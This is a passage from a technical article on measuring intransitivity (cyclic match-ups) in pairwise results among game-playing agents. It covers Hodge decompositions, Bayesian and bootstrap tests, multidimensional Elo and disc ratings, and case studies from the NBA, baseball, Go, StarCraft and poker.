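Home advantage is an unlikely explanation. It cancels when two teams host each other equally often, and in a standard season only 60 of the 435 pairs don't, because they meet three times. If playing at home is worth a quarter of the standard deviation of a single game's margin, those 60 pairs add only about 1.3 to R/σ², which varies by about 28 through noise alone.

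Injuries are harder to rule out as the cause of a cycle. Suppose teams A, B and C are equally good, but each is 6 points worse while its best player is injured. A plays B while B's best player is out, B plays C while C's is out, and C plays A while A's is out. Over the season, A beats B by 6, B beats C by 6 and C beats A by 6. These results form a perfect cycle, even though ratings would have fitted the teams' strengths on any given day.

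Injuries, trades and changes of form affect the test differently depending on when the games are played. If two teams' games are months apart, an injury, for example, usually affects only one of the games. The games then differ more from each other, which raises the estimate of σ² and makes a rejection less likely. If the games fall within the same few weeks, the injury shifts all of them together, as a real cycle would.

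One way to tell lasting cycles from temporary changes is to check whether the pattern returns. Singh and Davidov removed teams from each season until no circular triads remained, and called the removed teams cyclic. Cyclic teams had a 51 percent chance of being cyclic the next season, compared with 39 percent for other teams. Singh and Davidov also tested resampled versions of each season for additivity, using the previous season's cyclic teams as suspects. The test rejected additivity between 2 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the year. They conclude that departures from additivity are widespread but that the teams involved change from season to season.

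This comparison is crude. Many pairs meet only twice, and a 1-1 record counts as consistent with a cycle in either direction, so chance must account for many of the labels. Teams also change their players between seasons, which could end a real cycle. Still, these results don't show that particular match-ups recur. The NBA results are strong evidence against fixed ratings but much weaker evidence for lasting cycles. Fixed versions of programs are easier to study because they don't get injured and researchers can replay any pairing with the sides swapped.

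### Pairs that never play

A schedule without loops (a tree) can never reveal a cycle because, as argued earlier, ratings can match the results of every pair that plays. R is therefore zero whatever the true win rates are. A knockout tournament is one such schedule, so even a thousand games per match would not reveal a cycle.

A loop longer than a triangle is enough to detect a misfit, although Singh and Davidov state that their tests can do so only if the schedule contains a triangle with a nonzero curl. The earlier ring of four agents contains no triangle, but the ratings leave a residual of 1 for every pair, so R grows with the number of games.

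Sparse schedules hide cycles even when the games played form loops. If each pair plays with probability one third, on average only one trio of agents in 27 plays all three of its games. Ratings fitted to a sparse schedule also absorb more of any unusual result. Suppose one pair's log-odds deviate from an otherwise additive table. If 59 agents each play four opponents, the ratings absorb about half of the squared deviation, averaged over which pair deviates, compared with about 3 percent in a full round robin.

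Filling in missing pairs with random values before computing the cyclic share overstates intransitivity. Ecologists have sometimes done this with tables used to study which species or animals dominate others. Strang and colleagues explain that once the schedule connects all the agents, each added pair creates a new cyclic dimension, while the ratings still have only n - 1. Suppose ten agents have played only the nine games of a tree, so the observed cyclic part is zero. If someone fills in the other 36 pairs with independent random log-odds that vary about as much as the nine observed ones, the expected cyclic share rises to about 80 percent.

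Filling the gaps with the fitted rating differences causes the opposite error. The filled entries match the ratings exactly, so they add to the total but not to the cyclic part, and the cyclic share falls. An evaluator can avoid both errors by reporting the share for the pairs that played and stating how many pairs are missing. Estimating the share for the complete table requires a model that represents uncertainty about the missing pairs.

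### A Bayesian version of the split

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, propose such a model for records of wins and losses. The log-odds for each pair are

X_ij = r_i - r_j + the sum over all other agents k of Φ_ijk,

where Φ_ijk is the strength of a cycle among i, j and k. Many combinations of triangles produce the same table, so the model reduces these strengths to (n - 1)(n - 2)/2 independent weights, one for each cyclic dimension.

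A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data. The ratings have a normal prior whose spread the model estimates. Each cyclic weight has a horseshoe prior, which is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τλ. All the weights share the factor τ, which can shrink the whole cyclic part towards zero. Each weight also has its own λ, which lets that weight stay large if the data support it. If all the weights shrink to zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

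A sampling algorithm then draws thousands of tables that are plausible given both the prior and the results. Computing the cyclic share of each table gives an interval for the share, and the same method gives an interval for a triangle's curl.

Okahara and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with ten agents and 100 games per pair. When half of the cyclic structure was absent, their 95 percent intervals contained the true cyclic entries 93 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for an older Bayesian model by Spearing and co-authors, whose intervals were therefore much too narrow. When the data were fully additive, the new model's intervals always contained the true value of zero, so it produced no false positives for individual pairs.

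Okahara and colleagues then applied the model to Major League Baseball from 2020 to 2025, with 30 teams and about 28 games per pair. The estimated cyclic share was 61 percent (95 percent interval 48 to 73 percent), which they call strong evidence that baseball is far from perfectly transitive. But only 55 of the 4,060 triangles had a curl whose 95 percent interval excluded zero.

An interval well above zero for the cyclic share doesn't by itself rule out an additive league, because a squared size can't be negative and every plausible table therefore has a positive share. At 28 games per pair, the variance of each raw log-odds is about 0.14, which adds about 406 × 0.14 = 58 to the squared cyclic size. If baseball had no cyclic part and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, the rating part would be about 56. The raw cyclic share would then be around 50 percent from noise alone.

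The horseshoe prior is meant to shrink such noise, but Strang and colleagues warn that uncertainty in a Bayesian estimate can itself inflate the cyclic part if most pairs have played. One could check this directly by simulating baseball seasons without cycles, fitting the model, and counting how often the estimated cyclic share reaches 61 percent.

The 55 triangles are better evidence, since the model reported so few on additive data. But each pair of teams belongs to 28 triangles, so the 55 aren't independent, and a few unusual pairs could account for most of them. The six seasons also raise the same problem as injuries in the NBA, on a larger scale. Every team has played every other team each year only since 2023, so pairs from different leagues have met mostly in the later seasons, while rivals in the same division met throughout. A team that declined over these years would look weaker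 against the other league than against its division rivals, even if ratings fitted each season perfectly.

The model also gives the Los Angeles Dodgers a more moderate rating than the Bradley-Terry model does, which Okahara and colleagues attribute to advantages in particular match-ups. The Dodgers' cyclic entries are positive against most teams and negative against a few, including Houston and Boston. These entries must add up to zero, as in the cyclic part of any full table, so match-ups can explain which opponents the Dodgers do better or worse against, but not their average advantage in log-odds, which is entirely in the rating.

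### A bootstrap test and an interval for the share

A parametric bootstrap measures the noise floor by simulation. It works directly with wins and losses, for which Singh and Davidov only sketch a version of their test. In a round robin, the steps are:

1. Compute the log-odds matrix, with half a win added to each side of every record, and split it into its rating part and cyclic part.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same games.
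3. Simulate several thousand tournaments from the fitted win probabilities, with the same number of games for every pair, and split each simulated table exactly as in step 1.
4. Take the average squared cyclic size of the simulated tables as the noise floor. The proportion of them with a cyclic part at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.
5. Subtract the noise floor from the observed squared cyclic size, and subtract all the noise, including the noise in the ratings, from the observed total. The ratio of the two results is the corrected share.

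For step 5, the noise in the total is the average total in the simulations minus the squared size of the fitted Bradley-Terry table. If some pairs are missing, the simulations should omit the same pairs, and both splits should use the least-squares fit instead of row averages.

Suppose ten agents have played 40 games per pair, and the split gives a rating part of 34 and a cyclic part of 9. The raw share is 9/43, or 21 percent. If the fitted ratings resemble the equally spaced ones in the earlier table, the noise floor is about 4.4 and the total noise about 5.4, so

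corrected share = (9 - 4.4) / (43 - 5.4) = 12 percent.

Noise alone would produce a cyclic part of 9 or more in fewer than one tournament in a thousand. This is strong evidence that some of the cyclic part is real, although noise accounts for about half of its observed size.

These simulations can't provide an interval for the share, because they assume that the true cyclic part is zero. Simulating from the observed win rates doesn't work either, because those rates already contain noise and each simulation adds more, which makes the simulated cyclic parts too large.

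A better method is to try different true sizes for the cyclic pattern. For each candidate size, we keep the fitted ratings, add the observed cyclic pattern scaled to that size, and simulate tournaments from the resulting table. The interval contains every candidate for which the observed size of 9 falls within the middle 95 percent of the simulated sizes. In the example, the interval for the true squared size is about 1.7 to 8.8, which corresponds to shares of about 5 to 21 percent if we treat the rating part as known. The raw share is at the very top of this range.

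If the p-value is large, the interval will usually include zero, and its upper end is then the most useful figure. Reporting "at most 8 percent" limits how large the share could plausibly be, whereas "no significant cycles" could mean only that there were too few games. The corrected share can also be slightly negative. Averages over many populations should include the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

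The bootstrap treats games as independent. If games come in groups, such as several from the same opening position, results within a group may be similar, which would make the true noise floor higher than the simulated one. The simulations should reproduce this grouping.

To check for real cycles without a noise model, an analyst can split each pair's games into an earlier and a later half and compute the cyclic part of each half. The next step is to multiply the two resulting tables entry by entry and add up the products, counting each pair once. If the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average, and the sum estimates the squared size of the cyclic part that both halves share. The effect of an injury confined to one half would cancel too, while the effect of a match-up that favours the same side all year would remain.

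## How do ratings with several numbers represent cycles?

Several numbers per agent can reproduce some or all of the cyclic part of a table, which one number per agent can't. This works only if the way the numbers combine depends on the opponent.

### From fixed weights to discs

Suppose we rate chess programs separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and predict results from a weighted sum of the three skills. If w contains the weights and s_i the skills of agent i, the predicted log-odds are

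w·s_i - w·s_j.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that w·s_i is a single number. The model is therefore still Bradley-Terry, with r_i = w·s_i, and it cannot represent a cycle however many skills we measure.

A disc component avoids this by letting the opponent set the weights. Each agent has two numbers, u_i and v_i, and

X_ij = u_i v_j - v_i u_j.

The opponent's v determines how much u_i helps agent i, and the opponent's u determines how much v_i hurts it.

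We can draw the two numbers as a point in the plane. If R_i is the point's distance from the origin and θ_i its angle, measured counterclockwise, the formula becomes

X_ij = R_i R_j sin(θ_j - θ_i).

An agent is therefore favoured over every opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Its advantage is greatest at a quarter turn, and it is even with an opponent on the opposite side.

Three points on a clock face centred at the origin can represent rock, paper and scissors, with rock at 3 o'clock, scissors at 11 and paper at 7, all equally far from the centre. Each beats the one a third of a turn counterclockwise from it, so rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. At a distance of 1.07 from the centre, the favourite in each pairing has log-odds of 1 and wins 73 percent of the time. Moving the points outwards makes the results more lopsided, while an agent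 at the centre is even with everybody.

Ordinary ratings are the special case where v_i = 1 for every agent. Then X_ij = u_i - u_j, and all the points lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin.

### Splitting a table into discs

The real Schur decomposition, also known as the normal decomposition, writes any skew-symmetric table as a sum of discs. It looks for two perpendicular lists of n numbers, a and b, each of length 1, and a positive number λ such that

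X b = λ a and X a = -λ b.

The number λ and the vectors a and b give one disc, with agent i at the point (√λ a_i, √λ b_i). We start with the largest λ, subtract its disc from the table, and repeat until nothing is left, which takes at most n/2 discs. The discs are orthogonal and each has a squared size of λ², so a disc's share of the table is its λ² divided by the squared size of X.

*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. As with the first k components in that analysis, the first k discs approximate the original table as closely, by least squares, as any k discs can.

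Balduzzi and colleagues recommend subtracting the rating part first and decomposing only the cyclic part. For a given number of discs, this may fit slightly worse than decomposing the whole table, but the ratings still measure average performance. Each row of the cyclic part sums to zero, so the points in each disc average to the origin.

One disc can reproduce the earlier ring of four, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A with log-odds of 1, if the two pairs that never met are evenly matched. The agents sit a quarter turn apart, each at a distance of 1 from the origin. In the example where A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the disc for the cyclic part has A, B and C in the positions of rock, scissors and paper, and D at the origin. One disc is always enough for the cyclic part of three or four agents, and two are enough for five or six.

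### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues turned this into a rating system called multidimensional Elo, or mElo. With one disc, its predicted log-odds are

r_i - r_j + u_i v_j - v_i u_j,

and each further disc adds another term of the same form. The subscript in mElo₂ counts the numbers per agent besides the rating, so mElo₂ has one disc and mElo₄ has two.

The model needs a constraint, because ratings can hide in the disc. If we move every point by the same amount (a, b), the disc term changes by

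(b u_i - a v_i) - (b u_j - a v_j),

which is a difference between ratings. The same predictions could therefore come with quite different rating lists. Keeping the average of the points at the origin removes this ambiguity. In the paper's terms, the list of u's and the list of v's must be orthogonal to a list of ones. They must also be orthogonal to each other, which fixes the choice of axes, and to the coordinates of the other discs.

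The paper also requires orthogonality to the ratings, which is too strict. For three agents of unequal strength, this condition rules out any disc, even though ratings plus one disc can reproduce any three-agent table.

The update follows from the same gradient step as Elo's. Let e be the result minus the predicted win probability for i. After a game between i and j,

- r_i increases by K e and r_j decreases by K e;
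- u_i increases by c e v_j and v_i decreases by c e u_j;
- u_j decreases by c e v_i and v_j increases by c e u_i.

The published code uses K = 16 and c = 1, so the ratings move faster than the points. When i does better than predicted, its point moves in the direction a quarter turn clockwise from that of j's point. An agent in that direction has the greatest advantage over j.

Suppose agents i and j have equal ratings, with i at (1, 0) and j at (0, 1). The model gives i log-odds of 1, which is a win rate of 73 percent. If i loses, e is -0.73. With c = 0.1, both points move inwards to a distance of 0.93 from the origin, and the disc alone now predicts a win rate of 70 percent for i. Points that all started at the origin would never move, so they need different starting positions, which are usually random.

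### Eight Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo₂ on a table of win rates between seven versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen. They measured the Frobenius error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries. It was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo₂, or typical errors of about 11 and 5 percentage points per pair. The log loss fell from 1.41 to 1.27. (These can't be averages per game, since a coin toss would score 0.693.)

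Three of the programs form a cycle. One version of AlphaGo uses a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another uses a policy network, which suggests moves:

| | Observed | Elo | mElo₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, and mElo₂ picks the right one in all of them.

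This shows that mElo₂ can represent a real cycle, but it is weak evidence that mElo₂ predicts better than Elo. The paper tests both models on the table's 28 pairs, which they were fitted to, and not on new games. Elo has 7 free numbers and mElo₂ has up to 18, so mElo₂ should fit the table better even if the extra pattern it captures is noise.

### Disc ratings

Bertrand and colleagues decompose the whole log-odds matrix into discs, without a separate rating. They can do this because a single disc can represent either an order or a cycle. Which one it represents depends on the convex hull of the points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

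If the origin is outside the hull, all the points lie within half a turn around the origin. The agent furthest clockwise then beats all the others, the next one beats all but the first, and so on, so the disc is transitive. If the origin is inside the hull, every gap between neighbouring points is less than half a turn. Each agent then beats the next one counterclockwise, and the last beats the first, which forms a cycle through all the agents.

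At most one disc in a decomposition can be transitive. We can always rotate a transitive disc so that every v_i is positive. If two discs were transitive, their two lists of positive v_i would have to be orthogonal, but the dot product of two lists of positive numbers can't be zero.

For a transitive disc with positive v's, write s_i = u_i / v_i. The formula becomes

X_ij = v_i v_j (s_i - s_j).

Bertrand and colleagues call s_i the agent's strength, which determines who is favoured, and v_i its consistency, which determines how reliably the favourite wins. If all agents are equally consistent, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The full model fits the 0.55/0.95 table exactly, for instance with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.08, 2.4 and 1.2. Player 1 then ranks first but wins only narrowly.

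They also derive an update for single games, in which strength changes as in Elo but in proportion to v_i v_j. A surprising result between inconsistent players therefore changes their strengths little. An expected result raises both players' consistency, and an upset lowers it.

Bertrand and colleagues also tried models with several numbers on the series of tables that mixes an additive table with a cyclic one. The typical errors on hidden win rates were, in percentage points:

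| Weight of the cyclic table | Elo | mElo₂ | One disc | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

One disc fits a pure order or a pure cycle well, but it fits an even mixture of the two hardly better than Elo does. Two discs can represent one order and one cycle, and their errors are much smaller.

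The mElo₂ column is puzzling because a rating plus a disc in log-odds should reproduce every table in the series, including the additive one, which needs only the ratings. Vadori and Savani, who took their version of mElo from the same code, describe it as fitting win margins by least squares. Additive log-odds do not stay additive when converted to win margins, which would explain the 5-point error in the first row. The comparison is therefore more informative about the two scales than about whether ratings should have their own term.

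Bertrand and colleagues repeated the test on tables from programs playing real games, such as Connect Four and Kuhn poker. Averaged over all the games, discs predicted hidden win rates better than mElo while using fewer numbers per agent, though the same doubt about the scale applies. The gains were largest in Kuhn poker and Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields. In tables of pure noise, using more numbers made the predictions worse. Using more numbers also didn't help in Connect Four or on a small board of the strategy game Quoridor, and the paper doesn't explain why.

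### When the discs lose the order

Bertrand and colleagues call a table transitive if its largest disc is. Vadori and Savani object that this disc may not have the same favourites as the table. Their counterexample has four players who fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4:

| Pair | True win rate | Elo | Transitive disc | Elo after squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 94% | 78% | 91% | 57% |
| 1 beats 3 | 60% | 66% | 64% | 58% |
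| 1 beats 4 | 73% | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| 2 beats 3 | 53% | 35% | 40% | just over 50% |
| 2 beats 4 | 53% | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| 3 beats 4 | 81% | 70% | 57% | 54% |

Elo, the transitive disc and the rating part of mElo all rank player 3 above player 2, because player 2's heavy loss to player 1 outweighs its narrow win over player 3. With its disc included, mElo would reproduce this table exactly, since one disc is enough to represent the cyclic part for four players. The objection is to ranking players by the rating part alone.

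In rare cases, none of the discs is transitive. Vadori and Savani give a table of five perfectly ordered players in which the favourite wins 99.5 percent of the time in three pairs, 71.5 percent in one pair, and 50.5 percent in the other six. On the scale of win margins, the table splits into two discs, and both are cyclic. In the first disc, player 5 beats player 1, who beats player 2, who beats player 5. The second disc corrects the wrong result between players 1 and 5 but contains a cycle among players 1, 3 and 4. Only the sum of the two discs gives the right favourite in every pair.

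They therefore propose ratings that depend first on who is favoured. A table without ties is transitive exactly when there are numbers Φ_i such that

i is favoured over j if and only if Φ_i > Φ_j.

Game theorists would call Φ an ordinal potential. Elo ratings computed from squeezed win margins, as described earlier, are one example. The last column of the table shows the result. The ratings put the players in the right order, but converting them back into win rates gives the wrong probabilities. Player 1 gets a 57 percent chance of beating player 2, when the actual rate is 94 percent, and is certain to beat player 4.

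Their neural network learns the rescaling instead, together with discs for the cycles. With three cyclic discs, it picked the right favourite more often than the other methods in most games:

| | Elo | mElo | Discs | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Go, 4 × 4 board | 84% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Blotto | 77% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

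The percentages cover all pairs, including the nine tenths used to train the models, so they mainly measure fit to the training data. The network also learned three rescaling functions, which made it more flexible than the other methods.

A bigger drawback is that agents in the same cycle must get the same potential. In one sample of 20 AlphaStar agents, which play StarCraft, the top seven and the last each got their own potential, but the twelve in between shared one because they form one large cycle. In 67 of the 81 samples behind the comparison above, a single cycle ran through all the agents, so the method could not rank them. This can happen even when a ranking predicts every result correctly except one, in which the last agent beats the first 51 percent of the time.

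### What the discs mean

Bertrand and colleagues' test of the origin can still be used to check whether a particular disc is transitive. It is less informative about the whole table, because smaller discs can change the favourites. But a disc can give the wrong favourite for a pair only if the part of X_ij that it leaves out is larger than X_ij itself. So when the first disc accounts for nearly all of a table, any wrong favourites are mostly in close match-ups, like the 53 percent pair above.

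Strang and colleagues use the discs to interpret a game's cycles. They began with Kuhn poker, which in its usual form has three cards and one round of betting. They generated agents close to optimal play, computed each agent's expected winnings against every other, and split the resulting table into discs. The first disc accounted for 49 percent of the table's squared size and the second for 30 percent. Both show cycles between honesty and trust, in which bluffing loses to suspicion, suspicion to honest betting, honest betting to trust, and trust to bluffing.

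Increasing the deck from 3 to 13 cards raised the number of game states from 54 to 1,404, but the number of discs needed to reproduce 90 percent of the table rose only from 3 to 5.

They also analysed battles between 735 Pokémon, creatures whose types have built-in advantages over one another. The first disc was transitive and ordered the Pokémon mostly by speed. In the second disc, water, fire and grass types formed clusters round the origin in the cycle that the designers intended, although the method used only estimated battle outcomes.

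A disc doesn't always correspond to one strategic choice, though. Strang and colleagues use two discs, one for each of two interlocking cycles, to represent the five-option version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each option beats two others and loses to two. The first disc alone gives the right winner in every pair and accounts for 95 percent of the matrix's squared size. If a win counts as 1, its margins are 1.17 or 0.72, and the second disc corrects them to 1.

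Even perfectly ordered agents can need many discs. If the higher-ranked agent always wins and a win counts as 1, ratings explain about two thirds of a large table, as shown earlier. The first disc explains 81 percent and is transitive. All the later discs are cyclic, and they correct the first disc's smooth curve into a step. Strang and colleagues found a similar series of discs in a Blotto variant where one battlefield decides nearly everything, and they acknowledge that counting discs makes this simple game look complex.

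The coordinates are not unique either. Rotating all the points of a disc together changes no prediction, so an agent's u has no meaning apart from its v and the other agents' positions. If two discs have equal λ, we can also mix their coordinates without changing the predictions. This happened in ordinary Blotto with 75 troops and three equal battlefields. The first three discs together accounted for about 80 percent of the table, but a different mix could have made each one look quite different.

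### Estimating discs from sparse records

The Schur decomposition needs a complete table, which records of human games rarely provide. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate the log-odds directly from wins and losses. They choose the skew-symmetric table with the highest likelihood, subject to a limit on its nuclear norm:

2 × the sum of λ over all discs ≤ C n.

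This limits the total size of the discs instead of their number, so the table can contain a few strong patterns and many weak ones. It also makes the problem convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't global. When a step would exceed the limit, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every λ and drops the discs whose λ would become negative.

Their error bound has three main conditions:

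- the true table satisfies the limit;
- each pair can play at most a fixed number of games, each of which takes place independently with probability p, and p is of similar size for all pairs;
- p is at least of the order of log(n)/n, because with fewer games the agents would probably split into groups that never meet.

With high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated win rates is then at most a constant times

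C / √(p n).

The number of games per agent is proportional to p n, so quadrupling the number of games halves the bound. Lee and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate for all such tables. The second condition, which requires similar values of p, excludes most matchmaking, but they state that a version of the bound with a different rate holds without it.

They compared the estimator with Bradley-Terry on two sets of records, using half of the games for training, a fifth for choosing C and the rest for testing:

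| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Correct predictions, new estimator | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The new estimator's log loss was 11 percent lower for StarCraft and 3 percent higher for tennis. Lee and Chen attribute the difference to strategy, since StarCraft players choose among many combat units, while professional tennis players must avoid obvious weaknesses.

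The limit itself may explain part of the difference. The paper describes no comparable restraint on the Bradley-Terry ratings, which can become extreme for players with few games, so the StarCraft result may partly reflect less extreme estimates. In tennis, the limit may have been harmful because it also applies to the ratings. With C = 0.43, the standard deviation of the ratings can be at most about 0.21, or 37 Elo points, which is a very narrow spread for 723 players. Limiting only the cyclic part would avoid this.

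Lee and Chen also report that 70 percent of StarCraft triples violate strong stochastic transitivity in the estimated table. A transitive triple can violate it too, so these are not all cycles. If the log-odds were independent random numbers, 75 percent of triples would violate it. Most of the entries behind the 70 percent figure are extrapolations, because 98 percent of the pairs had never met.

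### Turning a disc back into a list

Sometimes an evaluator has to publish one list even though the results contain cycles. One criterion is to choose the order that maximises the product of p_ij over all pairs with i above j. This amounts to maximising the sum of X_ij over those pairs, a weighted form of the Kemeny rule, and in general it is NP-hard. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, prove that it becomes easy if the whole log-odds matrix is a single disc. Their algorithm has three steps:

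1. Add an extra point at minus the sum of all the agents' points.
2. Sort all the points counterclockwise by angle.
3. Starting just after the extra point, read off the agents.

This works because the sum to maximise is twice the signed area of a polygon. The polygon's sides are the arrows from the origin to each point, laid end to end in the order of the list, and the extra arrow closes it. Sorting the arrows by angle gives the convex polygon with the largest area.

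Here is one of their examples, with all log-odds divided by ten. The points, also rescaled, are A = (4, -3), B = (1, 3), C = (-3, -4) and D = (0, 2), and the win rates are:

| Pair | Win rate |
|---|---|
| C beats A | 92% |
| A beats B | 82% |
| A beats D | 69% |
| D beats C | 65% |
| B beats C | 62% |
| B beats D | 55% |

The extra point is (-2, 2), and reading counterclockwise from it gives the order C, A, B, D, which contradicts two of the six favourites. The order A, B, D, C contradicts only one, but it is about a quarter as likely as C, A, B, D because that one is the 92 percent favourite.

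If a disc's points average to the origin, as in pure rock-paper-scissors, the extra point is the origin and has no angle. The list can then start equally well at any point, so rock, scissors, paper is no better than scissors, paper, rock. The list has a definite top only if the average is away from the origin, which means that the table has a rating part.

The same geometry shows how secure the list is. The disc formula gives a value for each pair of neighbouring points in the closed circle, and δ is the smallest of these values. If δ is positive, it is the difference in log-likelihood between the best order and the runner-up. In the example, δ is 0.2, and the runner-up swaps B and D. If the true table is not exactly one disc, the list is still optimal as long as the absolute deviations sum to less than δ over all pairs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and lists often stay optimal under much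 larger deviations.

In simulations, fitting a disc also reduced noise. Liu and colleagues generated 5,120 tables of 14 agents, each from a single disc, and simulated games between the agents. They compared the fitted disc's order of the agents with the best order for the raw observed log-odds. The disc's order was better for the true table in 69 percent of cases with 4 games per pair, and in 86 percent with 64. This test favours the disc because every true table was generated from one.

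Another test used 3,600 small tables of language model comparisons, each with seven models of similar quality, five questions and one model as judge. On the 1,249 tables with a cyclic triangle, the new method came 44 percent closer to the best possible score than ordering the models by their total log-odds. On tables without such a triangle, two established voting rules did better than the new method. The fitted disc was cyclic for only 103 of the 1,249 tables, so in most of them the method worked by smoothing out the cycle.

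A computer can find the exact best order of seven agents almost instantly, so there is no need to approximate. With 18 agents it took 0.44 seconds. The new algorithm is more useful for large populations, but it needs a complete table. The theorem also doesn't hold for two discs, which ratings plus one disc generally form.

### How many numbers to use

Adding discs never worsens the fit to the games used for fitting, so the number of discs should be chosen on held-out games. An evaluator can fit ratings alone, then ratings with one disc, two discs and so on, and compare their log losses on the held-out games. If the losses are practically equal, fewer discs are better. Because the held-out games have then been used to choose the model, a final estimate of accuracy needs a third set, as in Lee and Chen's split.

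A rough calculation shows how much data a disc needs. On average, each extra number adds about 1/(2N) to the log loss per new game, where N is the number of games used for fitting. For the 59 champions of *ArtifactArena*, a first disc adds 113 free numbers. With 10 games for each of the 1,711 pairs, the disc costs

113 / (2 × 17,110) = 0.0033 per game.

For evenly matched agents, that equals the loss from a typical error of 4 percentage points in the win rates. The disc is worth including only if it corrects errors larger than this. With 100 games per pair, the threshold falls to 1.3 points. If there is no real cycle, the loss from including the disc can be about twice as large, because the disc is fitted to the largest pattern in the noise.

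The practical benefit of these ratings is uncertain. In tests by Tang and colleagues, ratings with several numbers per player predicted better than every single-rating system only for Hearthstone. For chess and Go, they predicted better than plain Elo but worse than TrueSkill, which also uses a single rating, so the gain over Elo may have little to do with cycles.

Extra numbers also make a leaderboard harder to read. Anyone can sort a column of ratings, but comparing two agents by their discs requires working out the angle between their points. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) proposes a simpler format called Elo-RCC. Each player has one rating and belongs to one of a few categories, and a small table lists how much each category gains or loses against the others beyond what the ratings predict. With three categories, the table has only three free entries,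 and a reader can look up the correction for any match-up. However, all players in a category get the same correction, even if some rely on the category's style much more than others.

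## How intransitive are the results of agents that play each other?

The rules of a game don't determine how large the cyclic part of the results is, because Go, StarCraft and even tic-tac-toe allow players whose results form any pattern. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this by constructing players that use their early moves to signal their identities to each other. Both players then look up the result that a chosen table prescribes for them, and one loses on purpose if necessary.

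The possible number of such players depends on how much information each can send before the result is decided. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, which is enough to produce any table of wins, draws and losses among 47 players. In Go, a player can send about 1,000 bits by choosing the order in which it fills half of the board, so there are cycles of at least 2^1000 players.

The way researchers choose agents strongly affects how cyclic the results are among agents that people actually build or play against.

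### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that in games people enjoy, cycles are common among middling strategies and rare among very strong and very weak ones. A plot of such a game, with strength as height and the extent of the cycles as width, looks like a spinning top.

They measured the width in two ways, one of which was to count three-agent cycles. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever agent i beats agent j and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal entry of A³ for agent i is the number of three-agent cycles that contain i.

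The other was Nash clustering. Here, a Nash equilibrium is a mix of agents that no single agent beats on average, such as equal parts of rock, paper and scissors. Nash clustering finds an equilibrium of the whole table, puts every agent in the mix into the first cluster, removes them and repeats with the rest. A transitive table without ties gives clusters of one agent each. In the earlier four-agent example, A, B and C form the first cluster and D forms the second.

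The two measures can give quite different impressions. In the earlier table, ten agents are in perfect order except that the last beats the first. This table has eight three-agent cycles but only one cluster with more than one member. That cluster contains the first, second and last agents, so a single win moves the weakest agent into the top cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues generated 2,000 strategies for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. They used standard search programs at various depths, with 50 random seeds for every setting. In each game, 900 of the strategies tried to lose. Each pair played two games, one with each side moving first. After they removed strategies with identical results, about 1,000 remained per game. A ninth table of results covered 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program.

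All nine tables had the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at medium strength, but the games Blotto and Kuhn poker did not. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as the strategies get stronger, because every fixed way of dividing the troops loses to some other way, so good players must mix many divisions. In a game like Connect Four, by contrast, a perfect player never loses a pair of games in which it moves first in one and second in the other, so it can't be part of a cycle.

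### How the sample makes the shape

The spinning top comes partly from how the researchers chose and counted the strategies. The lower half of the board-game tops depends on the 900 strategies that try to lose, which few tournaments would include. These strategies also widen the range of strength, which increases the rating part of the table, just as weak baselines do on a leaderboard. This may be one reason Bertrand and colleagues, who reanalysed the tables, found that the largest disc was transitive for Go and AlphaStar.

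Fixing the random seeds can also create cycles. The weakest search program makes random moves, and each table includes it as 50 separate strategies, one per seed. A fixed seed makes the program repeat the same choices, so one version may beat another every time. If every pair of these 50 versions had a winner and the winners were random, about 4,900 of their 19,600 triangles would be cyclic. These cycles would disappear if the program chose new random moves in every game, because it would then be evenly matched with itself. For agents that behave randomly, such as most language models, it is therefore better to measure cycles from win rates over many games than from one fixed run.

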